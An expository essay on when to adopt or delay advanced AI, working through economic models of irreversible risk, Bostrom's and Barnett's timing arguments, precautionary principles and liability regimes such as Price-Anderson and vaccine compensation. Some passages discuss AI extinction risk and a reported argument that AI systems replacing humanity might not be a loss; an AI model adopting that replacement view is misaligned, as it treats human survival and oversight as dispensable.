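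The planner learns by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has some chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes it a little less likely that one is coming at all. Let μ be her current estimate of that probability, and η the chance that a sector can't switch back. Let Q_N and Q_O be the output of the new and old technologies in a sector, g_N and g_O their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. Write d for the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, she should adopt it in a sector once

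Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector. The term in square brackets is what the sector would then lose forever, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a one-in-two chance of being trapped. The chance of being trapped in the first year is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. Both start equally good. Their formula gives these shares of the economy using the new technology,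 provided that no disaster has happened:

| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Share adopted, 2.6% growth | Share adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, beginning with the least dangerous sectors. Without the risk, the planner would switch the whole economy over as soon as the new technology surpassed the old one. The illustration slightly overstates the case for caution, because the two technologies start out equal and delaying adoption therefore loses very little in the early years.

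Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology in the right-hand column, which has larger potential benefits, takes almost 60 years to spread instead of about 40. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth means faster-growing damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more. At a 4 percent discount rate, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's loss if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. A few more years without the technology are a small loss by comparison. For the first two decades or so, however, the better technology's lead over the old one outweighs this, and the planner adopts slightly more of it than of the slower-growing one.

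The result depends on damage growing with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman instead fix the damage in each sector, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. They think growing damage fits most fears about AI, since better AI enables better disinformation and cyberattacks. It also fits extinction fairly well, because the loss includes everything people would have enjoyed in the future. The 3.8 percent case is extreme, though, because adoption in the model falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, which is 4 percent.

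### Why a single tax falls short

Firms in the model bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt the new technology sooner than the planner would. A tax on using it can correct this if each sector pays its own rate, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. The rate is higher where firms ignore more of the damage and where adoption is harder to reverse.

A single tax rate usually can't get sectors to adopt AI in the right order. Suppose a disaster would do damage of 2 in hospitals, all of which the hospitals would bear. In social media it would do damage of 5, but the platforms would bear only 1, because pervasive disinformation can ruin a democracy and still be profitable for a platform. It would be best for society if the hospitals adopted first and the platforms last. But the platforms have less to lose than the hospitals, so the platforms adopt first at any common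 tax rate. A higher rate delays both without changing the order. A single rate can work only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also suffer the most themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others decide whether to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it differs from the trial release that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose under the same name. Barring sectors this way can change the order of adoption, which a uniform tax can't, and combining the two policies generally works better than using either alone. The government would still have to know which sectors are the most dangerous.

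### Harms that only use reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. Gans thinks this assumption drives their case for delay. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm can show up only if people use the technology.

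Some harms seem hard to measure in a laboratory. Researchers there can measure whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't easily measure what happens to a generation of students who have one, because students and teachers will change their behavior in response, and some of the changes may be good.

His model has two periods. Suppose an AI application brings a benefit of 1 and may do harm of 2 in each period, and that the second period counts for a tenth less. If nobody could learn whether the application is harmful, adopting it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 50 percent. If full use in the first period reveals the truth and society can then withdraw the application, adopting it is worthwhile up to about 66 percent. Between these two thresholds, the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit, but society learns whether to keep using the application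 in the second.

Now suppose nobody can withdraw it, and the chance of harm is exactly 50 percent. The best choice in the first period is then to release it to half of its possible users. A wider release would teach more but leave society stuck with more harm if the news is bad. (Two of the paper's printed formulas contain algebra slips, so these figures come from its payoff equations.) Gans sums up the effect of learning on how soon to adopt, compared with a world where nobody learns:

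| | Society can withdraw it | Society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Sooner | Later if optimistic, sooner if pessimistic |
| Research reveals harm | No change | Later if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence. The case for delay therefore holds for an optimist who can't reverse adoption, however she learns. Gans adds a reason for a pessimist to release some of the technology.

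In the worked example, his objection removes the gain from waiting. If the planner can learn only by using the system, she will know no more next period than she does today, and waiting is worth 225. Building now is worth 250, so she builds. (If delay shrank the benefit but not the possible loss, waiting would be worth only 150.)

Economists had this argument about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger if only development can reveal its own consequences, but they thought it mattered which kind of knowledge was missing. An oil company off the California coast can't find out how much oil there is without drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down. They also pointed out that a little development might reveal as much as a lot. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells without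 committing to a whole oil field.

### Which model fits a catastrophe

Neither model is about extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster damages only the sectors that adopted the technology, and the others carry on afterwards. That assumption fits harms such as damaged schooling or AI-aided cyberattacks on particular industries, but not a system that could kill everyone, because keeping such a system out of nine sectors in ten would not protect the people who work in them.

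Their planner also learns mainly from the fact that nothing has gone wrong. This is informative if a risky system would be bound to cause disaster sooner or later, but it is much weaker evidence about a one-off gamble. In the worked example, a risky system has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. If society builds the system, takes the full risk and survives, the probability that the system was risky falls only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

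Gans says his paper concerns harms with recent precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* he assumes the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of technical progress, and finds that making companies liable afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Both results rely on someone being left to withdraw the product or sue. If a catastrophe kills everyone, no one can learn from it, so learning by doing can't justify risking it.

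Learning by doing could still help with catastrophic risk if using a system produced warnings well short of a catastrophe. Suppose a trial covers a tenth of the system's uses, earns a tenth of the benefit, and shows whether the system is the risky kind. If the trial also carries a tenth of the danger, it is worth 100 − 75, or 25. If the system is safe, the other nine-tenths of uses follow a period later, which adds 0.5 × 810, or 405. The total is 430, close to the 450 from learning without using the system at all. But the trial beats building at once only if its chance of causing a catastrophe if the system is risky is below 3.4 percent.

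So for catastrophic risk, the choice between the models depends on where the warnings come from. If researchers can find the danger in a contained or weaker system, the planner should wait for them to do so, as in Arrow and Fisher's forest example. If warnings come only from wide use, but early and in mild form, a limited release is better than a full release or a ban. If there would be no warning before the catastrophe, the planner would learn nothing about the risk by either waiting or building. She would have only her present estimate, and the Arrow–Fisher argument for delay would no longer apply, though delay may still be worthwhile if it gives people time to make the system safer.

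Time alone doesn't produce the research, either. Fisher and Hanemann stressed that information usually takes money and deliberate effort, and it isn't worth getting if it costs more than its value. In the worked example the information is worth up to 225, so a pause during which nobody ran any tests would lose most of its justification.

### A margin of safety

The calculations so far treat a loss of 15,000 as exactly 15,000 times as bad as a loss of 1. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that governments should sometimes be more careful than that, and he proposes two principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, which applies the idea of option value to government. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions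 against it as a margin of safety.

Sunstein gives two reasons for the margin. First, people don't grasp how much a very large loss matters even after it is discounted for its low probability, so a government that follows public feeling will do too little. Second, regulators may face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein mentions AI as a possible case.

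Part of this allowance needs only ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that even well-qualified commentators on AI overlook the simple rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The break-even risk also falls as the loss grows. For a benefit of $1 trillion, it is 6.7 percent if the loss is $15 trillion, but about 0.03 percent if every American dies. A strict cost-benefit analyst would therefore also reject the claim that a 1 percent chance of extinction is too small to worry about.

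A margin of safety goes further by setting the limit below the break-even risk. Suppose the break-even risk is 6.7 percent, and a regulator who distrusts her own estimates refuses anything above 2 percent. If she estimates a system's risk at 4 percent and is right, refusing it gives up an expected net benefit of 1,000 − 600, or 400. She accepts this to insure against the chance that the true risk is 20 percent, in which case the system would lose 2,000 on average. Refusing the system is worthwhile if she thinks the 20 percent figure has more than about a one-in-six chance of being right.

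The most extreme version is the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies a precautionary strategy of this kind, and prefers it to waiting until regulators can quantify the costs and benefits. The rule's weakness is that it ignores probabilities, though Sunstein describes it as tempting. A planner who followed it would refuse the system in the worked example even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. It makes sense only when she can't say whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion, and few people are that ignorant. AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely, but most aren't close to zero.

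Druzin and his colleagues, who are legal scholars, derive a legal duty from the same idea. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI even without scientific certainty about the danger. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning. Even if states have this duty, it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough, so a state could claim to meet it with very little.

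The best-known objection also comes from Sunstein, who argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every choice carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids all risky steps forbids everything. If AI is held back, a pandemic could arrive before the tools that would have stopped it, or a less careful country could develop the dangerous systems first. If either outcome could also be a catastrophe, the maximin rule may not favor caution.

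This is a good objection to precaution in general, but a weaker one to Sunstein's version, which asks for extra care only where the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. Most harms of going slowly are neither. The exceptions should enter the calculation with their own probabilities. If delaying AI by a year added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic that killed as many people as the AI catastrophe, the delay would have to cut the AI risk by more than 0.1 points to be justified on those grounds.

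There is also evidence that precautionary rules can reduce innovation more than intended. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35 percent after more companies faced a risk of liability. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that rules for particular uses of chatbots would work better than general precautionary ones. That approach is sensible for a medical or legal chatbot, where the harm comes from the use, but it does less to address dangers that come from a system's capabilities, regardless of who uses it or why.

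### Postponing the rules instead

A government can delay regulation as well as the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis has argued for delaying the regulation of AI. Option value gives that position some support, since the effects of a rule are also uncertain. Regulators who write rules today must guess which systems will be dangerous, and a bad guess could entrench a few large companies or push research abroad. Waiting would let them write better rules or learn that none are needed.

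The OECD chapter describes the same problem with climate change. Money spent on controls cannot be recovered, so some people want to wait until the science improves. But warming continues while they wait, and some of it is also irreversible. The planner has to weigh the money she would waste by acting too early against the damage that builds up before she acts.

We can do this by reversing the worked example. Suppose developers go ahead with the system, and rules that would remove the danger have an unrecoverable cost of 100. Without rules, the expected loss is 750. If the government regulates now, it pays 100. If it waits a year and learns which kind of system it has, it pays 100 only in the risky case, or 50 on average, but it also bears whatever part of the 750 falls during that year. Waiting is better only if that part is less than 50, or one-fifteenth of the expected loss.

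If the danger is spread evenly over the next twenty years, waiting a year exposes the public to a twentieth of it, and postponing the rules is right. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the period Hinton had in mind when he said that 10 percent was not unreasonable, waiting a year exposes the public to a tenth of it, and the government should regulate now. The government should also regulate now if a year would not settle the question, or if the rules would take a year to come into force.

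The answer also depends on the rule. A ban on training large models is expensive if it turns out to be unnecessary, and the researchers who leave may not come back. A requirement to test new models and report the results costs much less, and a later government can repeal it. Testing also produces the information that waiting is supposed to provide, so a government that postponed the requirement would learn little in the meantime.

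## Counting what delay costs

The build-or-wait example counted the loss from waiting as a tenth of the benefit, which assumes that everyone lives to receive the benefit later. Some people would die first, so writers who want AI sooner point out that both choices involve irreversible losses and have to be compared by the size of those losses. Most of the value of the lives saved would go to patients rather than developers, so deaths from delay count as a loss of uncaptured benefit.

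### A year of ordinary deaths

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). That is 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose a system that would end all of these deaths is ready for release but might kill everyone. Counting only lives, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

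The exact threshold is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If p is the risk of extinction today and d is the share of people who die because of a year's delay, the risk has to fall by more than (1 − p) × d/(1 − d).

| Risk of extinction today | Cut needed if AI would prevent all deaths | Share of the risk that a year must remove | Cut needed if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
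|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% | 0.07 points |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% | 0.07 points |
| 25% | 0.57 points | 2% | 0.06 points |

The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay, measured in percentage points, is nearly the same whatever the size of the risk, but it is harder to achieve when the risk is small. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should wait only if a year would remove most of it, while someone who puts it at 25 percent needs a year to remove only 1/44 of it.

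Slow adoption doesn't reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. If hospitals took ten years to adopt the new treatments, releasing the system a year late would push every step of adoption back by a year and still lead to a full year's worth of preventable deaths, spread over a decade.

Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold if AI's medical advances extend life only modestly. Suppose AI raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. Someone who dies while waiting loses the 20 years AI would have added, while someone killed in a catastrophe loses all 60, so the threshold falls to a third of 0.76, or 0.25 points. If AI instead cured aging and people lived for centuries, both would lose about the same number of years and the threshold would return to about 0.76.

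People who live through a delay also lose by it. If life after AI were twice as good, each person would lose the equivalent of half a good year out of 60 by waiting a year. That adds 0.83 points, for a total of about 1.1. In the modest case, then, better living accounts for more of the loss from delay than longer living.

### Barnett's case for people now alive

Barnett, whose case for speed rests on the gains to people now alive, says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point would not, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime.

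His figure is too high, since about 620 million people would die in a decade at the current rate. But if AI would prevent every death, a decade's delay would still have to cut the risk by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile, so both of his verdicts hold. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.8 points, and a decade's delay for a one-point cut would be just worthwhile. His second verdict therefore holds only if AI would prevent a larger share of deaths.

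Barnett sets aside effects over billions of years partly because nobody can predict them. He argues that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that few people would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would pay off over a billion years. He sees no reason to treat AI differently.

Barnett's other reason is that extinction caused by AI may not end civilization. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could build a civilization of their own. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would still be a disaster for the eight billion people alive. Some people object that machines lack consciousness and so have no moral value. Barnett doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, advocates of delay would have to show that delay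 prevents an AI takeover permanently rather than postponing it.

The replacement argument fits a loss of control to AI better than it fits misuse. If someone used a chatbot to make a pathogen that killed everyone, the remaining AI systems might not be able to keep the power stations running, in which case nothing would replace humanity. Unpredictability is also a weaker reason for ignoring extinction than for ignoring the distant effects of a housing policy, because although we can't predict what people will be doing in 500 years, we know there will be none if everyone dies this century.

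### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He argues that critics who liken it to Russian roulette forget that the player is already dying. Like Barnett, he counts only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, he supposes, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy if:

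(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if all 60 remaining years are also twice as good as life without AI.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m1 the yearly chance afterward, and r the rate at which research lowers the risk. His formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to:

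p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Above that level, another year of research saves more lives on average than ordinary deaths take. Below it, waiting costs more lives than it saves. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. Some of the resulting delays are:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
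|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast research is soon finished, and very slow research brings little improvement while people die waiting.

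Discounting the future lengthens the delays, because most of a 1,400-year life then counts for little. At a rate of 3 percent, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97 to 44 percent. A better life after launch shortens them. Bostrom also tries a version in which each additional year of life matters somewhat less than the one before. With research removing 10 percent of the risk a year, the results are:

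| Version | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3 percent discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last case, someone who starts at a 50 percent risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with the risk still at 20.6 percent. So even Bostrom's more cautious versions can lead to a launch with about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

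In Bostrom's more detailed model, most of the useful waiting comes after AGI is built. Until then, researchers can study only its predecessors. Afterward they can test the system directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes that safety improves very fast for the first few months, fairly fast for another year, and slowly from then on. The best strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for between a few months and a few years, and in many cases to speed up beforehand.

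### Deaths that come too early in the model

Bostrom's value for m0, a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, conflicts with his own count of deaths. At that rate, about 205 million people, or 2.5 percent of the population, would die in the coming year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 62 million. An average of 40 years left doesn't mean that a fortieth of people die each year from the start, because many people alive now are young and most of them will die decades from now.

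This matters little when the choice is between now and never, but it more than triples the loss from a short wait. If m0 is 0.76 percent instead, and research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, p* falls from 18.6 to 6.1 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If that rate averaged 1 percent, the best delay would be between eight and nine years.

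When research removes half of the risk each year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to 4.4 years for an initial risk of 20 percent, and from seven months to 2.4 years for an initial risk of 5 percent. Some of Bostrom's results still hold after the change. If the initial risk is 5 percent and research removes 10 percent of it each year, a year of research lowers the risk by only 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.72 needed to justify waiting, so launching immediately still maximizes the number of people who live.

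### Whose lives and whose choice

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a sum of life-years leaves out things living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, and he expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration without its assumptions. Bostrom replied that people also want happy lives for their parents, which is a reason against delay. He added that the calculation is meant to inform the patient's choice and that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

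Kulveit's worry about quotation was reasonable. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, titled his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". However, Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the ethical assumption determines the answer. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also noted that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens, so concern for those citizens describes policy better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Both can be right. A government that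 gave future generations even a small weight would reject many of the gambles in Bostrom's tables, because so many people could live in the future.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed, whereas superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would refuse.

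Bostrom's comparison omits an outcome raised by the pseudonymous commenter cousin_it, in which the owners of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a fate worse than a natural death. Any chance of such an outcome raises the expected harm of a bad launch, and longer lifespans would then increase that harm.

Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does test what would happen if it did. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause after AGI arrives grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary mortality has already fallen to the level he assumes after launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, so his main results don't account for that chance.

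Barnett doubts that narrower medical AI would be enough. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents to speed up medicine most, and thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, society can't have most of the cures without most of the risk. Nobody has measured how far the cures can be separated from the risk. The one-tenth figure in the earlier table could represent the share of deaths that only the dangerous system would prevent.

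### The same horizon on both sides

Bostrom argued nearly the opposite in 2003. As Barnett recounts it, *Astronomical Waste* held that faster technology might save billions of lives, but that extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future lives. By that count, a year's delay would be justified despite 62 million deaths if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about one part in a quadrillion, which almost any useful safety work would do. Bostrom has not withdrawn the argument. His 2026 paper reaches a different answer because it leaves the interests of future people for later work.

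The comparison in the last paragraph is lopsided because it counts future generations in the harm from extinction but only living people in the harm from delay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, has argued that a long horizon must apply to benefits and harms alike. Faster progress would benefit future people too, and a delay could make them lose a year of that progress.

Measuring the costs of delay and extinction over the same horizon raises the cost of delay but still does not justify speed. Suppose AI makes life twice as good for as long as humanity lasts, the population stays the same size, and humanity would last H more years. Measured in years of life with AI, a one-year delay loses half a year and extinction loses H years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1/(2H).

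| Years counted on both sides | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.25 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points |
| 1 million | 0.00005 points |

A longer horizon favors caution because a one-year delay loses one year however long the future is, whereas extinction loses all of it. Applying the long horizon only to AI's benefits is the more serious inconsistency, as when someone counts centuries of better lives for people not yet born but only 8.2 billion deaths from extinction.

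Barnett could accept this arithmetic and still favor speed. If an AI civilization would replace ours and be worth as much, extinction would not mean losing H years, and the long-run terms would largely cancel out. He could also argue that delay only postpones the danger. The table assumes that a year's delay lowers the total risk, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular delay would.

### The year or two that Amodei asked for

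In September 2026, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The request was a change of emphasis from Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström had criticized for insisting that there was no alternative to pushing ahead.

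About 124 million people, or 1.5 percent of the population, die of ordinary causes every two years. Amodei has put the risk from AI at between 10 and 25 percent. If advanced systems would prevent all ordinary deaths, a two-year delay would have to lower a 10 percent risk to about 8.6 percent, or a 25 percent risk to about 23.8 percent, to save more lives than are lost by waiting. If the systems would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the required reduction is less than 0.15 percentage points in either case.

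How much a delay reduces the risk depends on when it happens. If research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay lowers a 10 percent risk to 9.0 percent, which is too small a reduction to justify the wait if AI would prevent every death. If research removes 10 percent a year, the risk falls to 8.1 percent, which is enough to justify it. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress after AGI arrives that would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5.2 percent in 1.3 years, easily justifying the wait. But he chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

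A pause would also have to survive competition. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. He puts present leads at a few months, so a pause of a year or two would require an agreement among companies and probably between the United States and China. The ways he lists for a pause to backfire include development moving to less careful countries or secret military programs, and computing power accumulating so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. Any of these could raise the risk, in which case the 124 million deaths would bring no gain in safety.

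Barnett expects the time gained by delaying AI to do little for safety. He argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Learning by doing can't help if the first accident kills everyone. His examples also don't show that tests before release are useless, since aircraft makers run them too.

Nobody can observe a fall from 10 to 8.6 percent in the chance of something that has never happened, so the evidence would have to be indirect. A laboratory could hold back a finished system for six months and record how many dangerous behaviors its testers found that they would have missed before a prompt release. It could then check whether the fixes worked on tests its own researchers had never seen. If most discoveries came in the first few weeks, a short pause would do nearly as well as a long one, but if they kept coming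 at the same rate, the case for a two-year pause would be stronger.

Laboratories would also have to show that their work needs the extra time, since work that more staff or computing power could finish in three months doesn't need a two-year pause. The findings must also be able to change the decision. In Bostrom's simulations, regular safety tests improve the expected outcome by at most 3.6 percent, partly because he assumes the tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He adds that even good tests do little good if developers won't delay a release because of them.

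Forecasters could also estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk, which is what the decision depends on. In current surveys, AI researchers estimate how large the risk is. Each respondent could instead estimate the risk with and without a two-year delay under stated rules. Although the answers would still be guesses, the difference between them could be compared directly with the 1.4 points that the delay would cost at a 10 percent risk.

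## Whether benefits to the public should lower a developer's liability

A government that lets a company release an AI system still has to decide who pays if the system hurts someone. Judges and legislators have already faced this question with explosives, nuclear reactors and vaccines. Defendants often argued that their work benefited the public so much that they should pay for less of the harm.

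### When careful people still have to pay

Most accident law rests on negligence, under which an injured person collects damages only by proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful he was. In *The Case for AI Liability*, law professor Weil (2025) gives the example of a driver whose SUV has hit a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Negligence therefore governs only care, narrowly defined, while a driver who had to pay for every injury would also think about how much to drive. Weil expects a court judging an AI company to ask whether it used well-established safety methods, not whether it should have built the system at all.

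American courts apply strict liability to only a few activities, such as blasting. Many courts follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes section 520 of the second Restatement, which lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and the "extent to which its value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes". Under the last factor, a defendant whose work did enough good might owe nothing unless somebody proved him careless.

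The third Restatement no longer counts an activity's value directly against strict liability. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains that a court following it asks only whether the activity is uncommon and whether it leaves a significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity's value still matters to whether a person was negligent to engage in it.

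Who receives the benefit can still matter. According to the Institute's commentary, strict liability is more appealing when an activity puts third parties at risk and benefits only a few people. Simons points out that this factor concerns how many people benefit, and that a benefit to a few may still be large. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls a neighbor, the zoo is liable even if it wasn't careless, but a mauled visitor has to prove negligence because she came to enjoy the animals. By the same reasoning, a chatbot subscriber would have a weaker claim than a bystander who had never used one.

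Whether frontier AI counts as an uncommon activity depends on how a court describes it. More than 100 million Americans use generative AI, but only a few companies train the most capable systems. Shavell (2018) would drop the uncommonness test and consider only danger. He finds that courts treat very few activities as clearly uncommon, and that no other country he surveyed limits strict liability to uncommon activities. *Strict Liability* (1999), an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, argues that courts prefer negligence so strongly that this form of strict liability is nearly extinct.

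### Reactors and vaccines

Congress has limited or replaced ordinary liability for several industries, including nuclear power and childhood vaccines, to keep them going. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act helped encourage private investment by capping what each plant's owner could owe after an accident.

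The money comes in two layers. Each site buys as much liability insurance as the market offers, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year toward each reactor's share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so a full payment would take more than six years. Together the layers provide more than $16 billion. Congress would have to vote for any compensation beyond that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

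Victims can still sue, and after a serious release they don't have to prove negligence, because the operator gives up most of its usual defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018), an earlier edition of the same briefing, reports that no accident had cost the public more than the first layer could pay. The cap has therefore never limited a payout. At $10 million a life, the cap would cover about 1,600 deaths.

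Congress passed the vaccine law after a surge in lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the number of suits rose from nine in the four years to 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and the third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of it. Like the flu shot, the vaccine also protects people other than the recipient, so a shortage would have harmed people beyond the families who couldn't get a dose.

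Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a family must first bring a vaccine injury claim against the federal government, in a special court. The family doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the child suffered an injury on an official list within a set time after the dose, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program, funded by an excise tax on each dose, pays for medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A family can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but it can't win damages for side effects that the manufacturer couldn't have avoided. The Supreme Court read this as barring any claim that a safer design was possible. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then make sure manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced.

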